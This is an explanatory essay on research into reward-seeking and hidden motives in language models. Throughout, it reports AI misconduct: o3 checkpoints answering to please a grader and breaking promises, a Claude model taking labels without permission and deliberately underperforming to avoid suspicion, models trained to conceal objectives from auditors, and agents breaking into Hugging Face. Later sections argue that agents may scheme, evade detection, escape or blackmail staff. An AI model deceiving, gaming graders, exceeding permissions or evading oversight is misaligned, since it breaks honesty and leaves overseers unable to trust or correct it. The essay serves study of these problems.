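Shuffling a list of flights can show whether an agent chooses flights by price or by position, but it can't show whether the agent is pursuing a cheap flight for the traveller or the grader's approval, because the grader also approves of cheap flights.

Suppose a grader accepts a software patch exactly when the patch fixes the bug. An agent that cares about the software and an agent that cares about the verdict will both write patches that fix bugs. A tester who wants to know which kind of agent this is can apply Bayes' rule to its record:

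$$\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{task}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{approval})}{P(\text{task})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{task})}$$

The last fraction is 1 because both goals predict the same record, so a tester who starts at even odds is still at even odds after ten thousand good patches. To tell the goals apart, the tester needs a situation where what the grader rewards differs from what the users want, and where the agent believes that they differ.

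### Reward-seeking and specification gaming

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat, so any measurement applies only to the kind of task tested. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

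People often confuse reward-seeking with specification gaming. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward and acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Games the specification** | The CoastRunners boat circles to collect points | A model hard-codes the answers to its tests because it concludes that this will score higher |
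| **Behaves as intended** | A model solves a coding task without considering its score | A model sees that it could hard-code the answers, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice |

The model in the bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to detect. It would show no cheating on a benchmark like CheatBench as long as it expected cheating to be caught.

Sometimes an agent's motive is plain. In one test, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A block of metadata, seemingly included by accident, described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

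### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that an agent trained on reward will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the rewarded action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot with a rule that runs a grabbing routine whenever its rubbish detector fires near the centre of its view. A reward for tidying up strengthens that rule, but the rule doesn't refer to reward, and the robot may have no concept of it. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, an agent could earn full reward by memorising a table of good actions.

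Turner's argument is right about what follows from the training method alone. The CoinRun agent was rewarded in training and learned a habit of running right. But the argument leaves open which computations get strengthened, and thinking about the grader is one computation that could be. A tidying robot can't think about its grader, but a language model can, because it has read about exams, unit tests and scoring rubrics before its first reward. If thinking about what the grader will check improves the model's scores, then on Turner's account training should strengthen that habit.

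Some models have learned to aim their actions at the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to bring out this behavior in two o3 checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training). The checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the final action was aimed at the grader but the reasoning did not mention the grader. Anthropic documents another case, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct labels for a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

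So Turner's logical point still holds, but it is less reassuring about language models than it was in 2022. Turner predicted that agents would not come to value reward intrinsically and above all else. None of this evidence refutes that prediction, because a model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would behave in the same way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current agents as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly consistent with a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

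### A test that changes what the model believes

Reading a model's reasoning can turn up striking examples, but it is a poor way to measure what the model is pursuing. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, and the reasoning it does write may not connect clearly to its actions. Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs about its grader and measure how much its behaviour shifts to match.

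The obvious way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Capable models may disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised a planted conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. The researchers therefore put the belief in place by further training, before the task begins:

1. They choose a matter of style with no right answer. A Python programmer can build a list with a "comprehension", which takes one line, or with a longer for-loop. The other two choices are single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors gracefully or stops at once.
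2. They choose two authorities. One is usually the grader. Its rival is the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union law.
3. They describe two opposite worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and the leadership wants for-loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. A language model expands each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
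4. They train one copy of the model on each world.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI model complying. If they did, the trained copy might just imitate the models it had read about.

The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the result the grader gap:

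$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* is its opposite. *R*(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that learned that the grader *G* wants it and the rival authority *D* wants the opposite. If that copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the other copy uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with *D* and zero for one that ignored both.

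The test includes a rival authority because an earlier version without one failed. The researchers had trained several models to please different authorities, then used documents to teach each model what a single authority preferred. The models responded about equally whichever authority the documents described. Their reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model devoted to its users might guess that they share the grader's taste. Putting the users and the grader in open conflict rules out that inference.

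Percentages are hard to compare near 0 and 100, where a rate has little room to change. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate *R* to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting.

### Keeping a promise when the grader wants the task done

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In their test, an agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't complete its programming task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

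| o3 checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

The odds that the late checkpoint broke its promise were 6.7 to 1 in the first condition and about 1 to 10 in the second. A model that put its developer first would have shown the opposite pattern, and a model firmly committed to honesty would have kept its promise in both. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it.

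The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so the result doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Perhaps the checkpoint already expected graders to reward finished tasks, so it learned nothing new from the first set of documents.

The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set than before, probably because both sets contain long discussions of honesty. The absolute rates therefore partly reflect the method, so the difference between the two copies is better evidence.

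In a second test, the model suffers a penalty unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small early in training and large later. All these checkpoints come from a run that trained capabilities but not safety, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

### How far to trust the measurement

A later checkpoint might show a larger gap because it is better at absorbing documents, or because it reasons for longer, which gives it more chances to recall them. If either were the explanation, the later checkpoint should also favor one authority over another more strongly when neither is the grader.

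To check, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They averaged the results over 14 programming evaluations. The gap grew in all three pairs that included the grader. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little in the three pairs drawn from users, leadership and EU law. This is good evidence that training changed how the model treats graders in particular.

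The growth was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but mixed on programming tasks combined with a moral dilemma and on a set of real-world agentic exercises, which are the closest of the four to everyday work. The trained copies also seldom recalled the documents in some environments, so a small gap there could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or only that it didn't recall the implanted belief.

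Nobody knows the true motive of an o3 checkpoint, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose motives they had chosen. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model whom to please, kept the runs where it had done so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority looked like its own aim, and trained the model on the rewritten runs.

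On short Python problems, the test identified the right authority every time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. This is plausible, since the training did move the gap towards users. But a tester who didn't know the model's history would have read the result as mild reward-seeking. A change between two versions of one model is therefore more informative than a small gap in a single version.

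Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit coding tests provided an independent check. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's view that this model had adopted hacking less strongly. The documents didn't mention the exploits the models had learned, so the rise suggests they had learned something broader than those specific techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov drew a more modest conclusion from their experiments with the same two base models, which seldom searched for a reward function to exploit. The two findings are compatible if a model can aim for the grader's approval without making much effort to find out what earns it.

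*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested whether the o3 result also appears in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one family of models, and the cause could be Olmo's training, its abilities or how well the models learned from the documents. The result is still some evidence against treating the o3 trend as a general rule of reinforcement learning.

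### Why training might select for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that go straight at the task. Let *p* be the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, *x* their average score and *y* the average score of the direct attempts. The toy model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

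$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(1-p)\,(x-y)$$

Suppose that reasoning about reward adds 0.2 to an attempt's score. When 1% of attempts include this reasoning, that share grows by about 0.002 per unit of training. At 50%, it grows 25 times as fast. If the advantage stayed constant, the share would take about 23 units of training to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 46 units to reach 50% from 0.01%.

Reward-seeking's advantage may not last long enough for it to spread. While reward-seeking is rare, the agent gets nearly all its practice at direct attempts, and the toy model assumes that either approach can eventually reach a perfect score. If direct skill catches up first, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and direct skill improves slowly enough. It can also win if the two approaches start out equal but the agent improves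 at reward-seeking much faster than at direct attempts.

Adding environments can favour reward-seeking over direct skills, because a model that learns to work out what the grader rewards in one environment becomes more likely to do so in others. Suppose each environment passes on a tenth of its effect to every other. With 11 environments, the push towards reward-seeking in each is twice as strong as it would be alone, and with 101 it is 11 times as strong. Direct skills carry over too, but a method for parsing dates is little help in a logic puzzle. In simulations, more diverse environments increased reward-seeking as long as it raised scores on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills did. More diversity could offset a lower starting share of reward-seeking, and the trade-off approximately followed a power law.

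*Physics of RL* acknowledges that the model makes some strong assumptions. One is that getting better at the task directly doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. One commenter objects that the model ignores the extra work of thinking about the grader, which training might remove if the agent has to solve the problem anyway. Another suggests that motives specific to one kind of task could make the best strategies for that kind of task easier to find. The proposed next step is to build small language models in which researchers can set the starting share and the advantage, then test whether the equations predict what training does.

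Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a more general approach. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make any trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several training pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

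If that is right, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation can strengthen reward-seeking. The remedy is to vary the training environments, for example by moving the coin or shuffling the flights, so that pursuing a wrong goal no longer earns reward. A designer who does this for every coincidence in the training data will remove one wrong goal after another, but seeking the grader's approval will still earn reward in all of those environments.

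The tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning also affect what it ends up pursuing. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies tendencies that are already common. The replicator equation has the same property while a trait is rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training favours equally, so there is no particular reason to expect it to emerge over the others. Redwood adds that methods such as inoculation prompting might lead training to favour the intended motive almost as much.

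### Auditing a model with a planted goal

The contrastive test checks for a motive that the tester already suspects, but auditors often don't have a particular motive in mind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how well people can find a motive in that situation. They trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

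All three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. This fits the idea that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that the team with limited access was the one that failed.

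In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places or film recommendations. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these errors. The finished model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

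In the last stage, the researchers trained the model to resist an automated interrogator that tried to make it confess. Before this training, the model would explain under questioning that its unusual habits came from biased reward models. Afterwards, when asked why it had given odds as well as a percentage, it said it simply found this format helpful. It almost never confessed, even when the interrogator had been told the secret.

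Two less direct methods also stopped working. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other it completes a third-person description of "the assistant". Marks and colleagues had got revealing text from 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with these methods, but Sheshadri and colleagues found almost nothing in 100 samples with each. The difference for the first method may be due to chance, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no confessions in 100 samples about 30% of the time. The second method clearly did worse on the new model.

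Looking inside the network was more productive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into "features", many of which respond to something recognisable. One of the 20 most active features responded to behaviours that have little in common except the hidden objective: giving a country's population in brackets, adding pointless decimals, recommending a film and urging the user to vote. It also responded to the invented documents.

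But the researchers knew the objective when they went looking. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a new game with human teams, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of grader awareness in models that nobody had deliberately given a hidden goal, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the results. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a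 correlation because it shows that the model was using the representation. But according to Anthropic's system card, the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. Anthropic also reports there that sparse autoencoders, the tool that worked on the Llama model, did not detect grader awareness.

Developers increasingly leave audits to other language models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them. When they tried to train a better auditor, their first two reward functions produced the problem they were trying to detect, teaching the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

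Training the auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when some of the models had nothing to hide, so that the auditor would learn not to raise false alarms. A small model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, but they scored only 14.0 and 13.1 on realism. This could undermine the rest of the audit, because a target model may behave differently if it can tell it is being investigated.

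### Working out motives after an incident

Investigators of a real incident can't control what the agent believes or give it a known goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, inferred the agents' motives from what they had done and written. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

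The break-in alone is consistent with both motives. Telling them apart requires details, such as which files an agent looked for, what it did with them and what reasons it gave at the time. An agent that wanted only the answers would have little use for the scoring rules once it had the answers. Such inference can be persuasive when many details agree, but it lacks the comparison that makes the contrastive test strong, because nobody can rerun the incident with agents that hold a different belief about the score.

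Reward-seeking doesn't seem to explain everything that happened. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the contrastive study, says further investigations should above all try to understand the cases where agents did not act as if they were simply seeking reward for the current task. He also notes that the models in the study had almost certainly never trained in groups, whereas newer ones presumably have. A motive measured in one agent working alone may poorly predict what hundreds of agents do together.

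### What each method can miss

Suppose a coding agent has picked up a preference for one cloud supplier and recommends it whenever the choice is close. The contrastive test for reward-seeking would correctly show a gap of zero, because the agent doesn't care about the grader. But a tester would be wrong to conclude that the agent has no unintended preferences. If the preference came from promotional text, somebody who searched the training data might find the cause quickly.

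Training on thousands of correctly graded tasks could teach an agent to seek reward. A search of the training data could then easily find nothing, because each task and each reward would look fine. In the auditing game, the hidden objective came from documents that described it, so the teams with access to the data had something to find. Their results may not carry over to a motive learned from rewards.

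| Method | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | Transcripts | Motives that the model doesn't write down |
| Questioning the model | Ability to send messages | Goals that it has learned to conceal |
| Contrastive beliefs | Ability to train copies | Motives unrelated to the chosen authorities, and beliefs that don't surface in the task |
| Searching the training data | The data | Goals that no single example reveals |
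| Examining internal features | Weights | Motives that the tool doesn't isolate, or features that the auditor misreads |
| Reconstructing an incident | Logs | Other motives that would have left the same logs |

Most of these methods can also become less effective as models change. The contrastive test depends on a model believing false documents. Højmark and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs, but a more capable model might notice that an OpenAI leadership policy on quotation marks does not fit well with the rest of what it knows. It would then be in the same position as GPT-5.5, which recognized that it was being tested and gave the answer it thought the testers wanted.

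## Arguments that testing behaviour cannot be enough

GPT-5.5 gave the testers the code it thought they wanted, and they couldn't have learned why from the code itself. There are two arguments that more testing can't solve this problem. Steven Byrnes argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a capable agent will learn to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that trial and error fails where the danger is greatest, because designers can't fix problems they can't see.

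### The penalty for lying

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a reward model that rates a chatbot's answers. Byrnes thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist.

A developer who wants to penalise lying can penalise only the lies that the grader notices. Byrnes's argument builds on this in three steps:

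1. **Graders miss things.** No grader catches every lie or broken rule, so the agent sometimes earns reward for one.
2. **The agent learns the difference.** A capable agent comes to dislike getting caught and to like getting away with it.
3. **The motive spreads.** An agent that likes getting away with small things would also like to get away with large ones, such as secretly copying itself to the internet to gather money and power.

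A scheming agent pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. Test scores depend on visible behaviour, so a schemer that expects a test to catch misbehaviour will behave well and pass.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet. Such an AI would learn a model of the world, plan with it and score its plans with a learned value function. He expects the argument to apply to language models too if most of their competence eventually comes from reinforcement learning instead of human text.

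Byrnes's conclusion is about what the agent wants. An agent that would escape if it could do so safely still counts as a schemer even if it never gets the chance, though Byrnes would be delighted with that outcome. So no record of good behaviour can refute his conclusion, and any evidence has to bear on the three steps of his argument.

### How good the grader has to be

Anthropic's review of its training environments showed that graders miss things, and hardly anyone disputes this. People disagree about how much a grader can miss before it matters.

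Suppose that an agent that breaks a rule gains 1 point if the grader misses the violation and loses 9 points if the grader catches it. The grader catches 99% of violations in half of all situations and 1% in the other half.

| Agent's policy | Average where the grader catches 99% | Average where it catches 1% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never breaks the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always breaks it | −8.9 | 0.9 | −4 |
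| Breaks it only where detection is unlikely | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

An agent that can't tell the two kinds of situation apart does best to obey. One that can tell them apart earns more by breaking the rule selectively. With a chance *q* of detection, a violation pays whenever

$$(1-q) - 9q > 0$$

which means whenever *q* is below 10%.

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that AI assistants that help with grading don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In the example, catching a little over 10% of violations in every recognisable situation would be enough. The reader also complained that Byrnes seemed to treat the misbehaving AI as perfectly capable and only the helpful ones as flawed. Trusted humans could oversee a weak AI, which would help them oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on.

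Byrnes agreed that this objection was valid and revised the passage. He now grants that AI assistants might stop an agent of similar ability from sliding very far. But he still expects an imperfect grader to produce an agent that wants to avoid detection.

The reader seems to be right about the reward, but meeting that lower standard wouldn't give the agent the intended goal. If breaking rules is never rewarded in training, an agent that dislikes lying gets the same reward as one that dislikes being caught, so the reward gives training no basis for favouring either.

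A grader's rare mistakes can become common, because an agent that is rewarded for a lie is likely to repeat it. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their coding exploits without any hints and then used them regularly. The mouse-and-cheese experiments suggest that a few missed violations might do little harm, because situations that separated two goals often had little effect on training when they were rare. But the designers fixed the share of unusual levels in those experiments, so the agent could not make them more common.

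Another option is to have the grader lower its score for anything unfamiliar. Byrnes replies that this would also stop the agent from having new ideas. Another reader suggests subtracting several standard deviations of the grader's uncertainty, say five, from its score. A plan with an estimated value of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 3, while a plan with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5. The agent could raise the second plan's score by first running a small, safe experiment to reduce the uncertainty. This is a sensible way to treat strange plans, but it wouldn't help much with a good lie, which looks like ordinary honest work and so leaves the grader with little uncertainty.

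### What punishment teaches

The obvious response to missed violations is to set honeypots, which are traps that give the agent a fake chance to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check. They might also deter misbehaviour, because an agent that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity may avoid both. However, he expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell the difference.

He doesn't think that punishing an agent for falling into traps will change what it wants. His example is a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot broke out, the gate was open and a bus was waiting outside, nobody would expect the prisoner to sit in the cell until the police arrived.

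The prisoner example is less persuasive than it looks, because the prisoner wanted freedom long before going to prison, whereas an AI's wants come largely from the training in question. Byrnes gives a better example. Someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one learns that this scone was bad, and perhaps how to spot the next bad one, but still likes good scones. Similarly, an agent that has got away with breaking rules would learn from a trap how to recognise traps.

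This still assumes that the agent has separate concepts for successful and failed rule-breaking. Training might instead favour the simpler rule of never lying. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms already learn exceptions when doing so increases reward. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue.

The Absent Supervisor gridworld tests this step almost directly. The largest model that Çağatan and Zhao trained there seems to have learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was away. This supports Byrnes's argument, though the grid was very small and the supervisor's presence was plainly visible.

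The promise-breaking results for the late o3 checkpoint, a much more capable model, support the same conclusion, because the checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. But the checkpoint came from a run without safety training, and the student project on Olmo 3 found no similar growth in reward-seeking.

Evidence that punishment works is harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats far less than GPT-6 Astra, which could mean that it cares more about honest work or that it is better at recognising what testers object to. Anthropic's misaligned coding model is a little more informative. Safety training on chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, as Byrnes would expect. Training on more varied prompts worked better, and he would presumably say this was because the agent expected detection in more places. An optimist would say that the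 agent learned the intended lesson, and the published scores fit both explanations.

### From small lies to large plans

Byrnes's most dramatic step is from minor dishonesty to escape. He argues that an agent with almost any goal would benefit greatly from having a copy of itself loose on the internet. The copy could buy computing power and hire ghostwriters for an agent trying to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for one trying to maximise its reward. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find strategies that would earn more reward.

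He compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says it would be fun to go to space. The child is sincere, but there is no danger of them stealing a rocket. Stopping the child from *wanting* to go would mean preventing every thrill from a hill or a climbing frame.

The reader who defended imperfect overseers also objected that training rewards an agent only for what happens within a limited time, which is currently short. Secretly gaining power should appeal to the agent only if it increases its reward within that time. Redwood Research similarly describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode. Such an agent would gain little from an escaped copy that might become powerful next year.

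MONA (Myopic Optimization from Non-myopic Approval) deliberately uses this limit. The training optimises over a short period and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term effects. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make the AI much less capable. Another reader expects developers to lengthen the training period, perhaps to a year or more, because many valuable tasks don't break into short pieces.

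Byrnes also replies that planning isn't tied to the length of past training, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. This is a fair point about people, but the o3 checkpoints broke promises in order to finish their current task. That shows reward-seeking within a task and isn't evidence about plans that extend beyond it.

The evidence on how far misbehaviour spreads is also the most divided. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments showed the kind of escalation Byrnes predicts. Some other experiments also found that cheating led to broader misalignment, but Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none in two models that had discovered the cheats for themselves. Their result is arguably the most relevant because Byrnes's argument is about agents that discover what they can get away with, though the two models may not be capable enough to show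 the effect.

Even a bad motive needn't lead to catastrophe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need AIs with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. An AI of middling ability could be safe with somewhat alien motives if it had no long-term goals to pursue that far. This weakens the argument that a flawed reward leads to disaster, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to find by testing.

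### Why current chatbots haven't tried it

Developers already train chatbots on behaviourist rewards, and these chatbots don't seem to be waiting for a chance to launch coups. Byrnes answers that training on human feedback is a weak form of reinforcement learning. Most of a chatbot's competence comes from predicting human text, and developers limit how far the reward can change the model. Without that limit, a chatbot that found an error in its reward might write "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless, whereas a powerful planner would do something more effective to get reward.

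He is more worried about training on tasks with checkable answers, because models trained that way have often lied and cheated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons of reasoning models support this.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument. Byrnes sees only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which makes it ruthless by default. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers would have to rely on search to go further, and the influence of human text would wear off.

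One reader replied that a really good imitation of people would include how they invent things, with their social instincts intact. When Byrnes wrote in February 2026, he believed that language models got almost all their abilities from imitation, but the reader pointed out that the share from reinforcement learning was growing. If that share keeps growing, Byrnes's argument about rewards applies to more of what a model has learned.

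Experiments can address whether early training wears off. Brown and Young's maze agents still valued features of their first target after a second round of training that no longer rewarded those features. This is mild evidence against complete dilution, though coloured shapes are very different from kindness, and two rounds of training are very different from what Byrnes has in mind.

### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

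Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that depends partly on what is going on inside the agent. If the function could detect an intention to deceive, it could penalise a lie that no observer would discover.

He thinks the human brain already does something like this. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes an "Approval Reward" that makes you feel good when a friend is paying attention to you and seems pleased. You get a weaker version of the same reward when you only imagine what the friend would think. On this account, that is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

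Byrnes argues that secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules wouldn't have the same effect. The person would press the button only when they noticed the robot following the rules, so the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them.

A reader pointed out that a thought-reading reward can fail in the same way. If the reward depends on an internal signal of sincerity, an agent can learn to produce the signal without being sincere. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" then describes this reward too, except that the agent has to fool a detector inside its own head. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks curiosity rewards, for instance, make the problem harder even though they aren't behaviourist. He also says he hasn't worked out exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for the better kinds of reward.

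Current tools for reading a model's thoughts aren't good enough to settle this. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that a reward based on reading thoughts may be possible, but sparse autoencoders failed to detect such awareness. In the replication of the auditing game, training a model against an interrogator taught it to stop confessing, but it kept its hidden objective. That training acted on the model's words, so the result is only indirect evidence about training that acts on its internal activity.

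Including a thought-reader in the reward would also spoil it as a test. A clean reading is useful evidence about motives when the tool played no part in training, but if the agent was rewarded for clean readings, they have the same weakness as good behaviour. A developer who trains with one such tool would need a different one for testing, and the two would have to fail in different ways.

### Whether human kindness proves that it can work

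Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward function produces agents that care about others. To copy it, researchers would have to know how it works. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) tries to solve the central puzzle of how genes could reward a thought about another person's feelings when each brain learns its concepts from scratch.

Byrnes starts with the example of spiders, where an inborn circuit in the brainstem reacts to something that skitters. A learning system then learns which thoughts tend to accompany the reaction, so that the word "spider" or a cobweb can later trigger it when no spider is present. Byrnes proposes that other circuits react to human faces and voices, and that learning extends these reactions to the mere thought of a person. At such moments, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling that arises can then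 indicate what the other person feels, and inborn circuits can reward or punish it.

Byrnes is very confident about the general division of the brain into learning and inborn parts, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 preprint of the same work still has "a sketch" in its title.

Even if the neuroscience is right, the analogy shows only that a learning system with some reward can come to care about others at least some of the time, which is less than a designer would want. Byrnes himself makes an exception for sociopaths, and the circuit he proposes for compassion also produces spite towards people one dislikes. Approval Reward leads to status-seeking and blame-avoidance as well as pride in good conduct. People are also good at persuading themselves that their friends would approve of what they were going to do anyway, which looks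 a lot like fooling an internal detector.

Human kindness also develops in special conditions. Children spend years depending on much stronger people, and most adults face consequences for behaving badly because others have similar power. Byrnes notes that an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Nobody knows how much of human kindness depends on these conditions and how much on the reward.

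Approval Reward also makes tests less reliable, because an AI might pass every test of its motives and then change them when it starts to admire somebody else. An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to keep that goal, since it can't achieve it if it stops wanting it. Byrnes argues that Approval Reward creates no such pressure, because people will happily change their desires if their friends and idols would admire the change. He expects that an AI with this reward could change at least as much on reflection as people do.

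The analogy therefore justifies research on such rewards, but it is weak evidence that one would be safe. No experiment has tested one because, according to Byrnes, nobody knows how to write the reward. Language models may have picked up something similar by imitating people. Byrnes takes no position on whether it would survive as the models become more powerful.

### When trial and error breaks down

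Byrnes argues that a certain kind of reward produces a hidden problem. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that engineers' usual method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it can't deal with hidden problems, whatever produces them. He thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works for it, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where the method fails. Besides a sudden jump in capability and deliberate deception by an AI, he describes three other ways it can fail.

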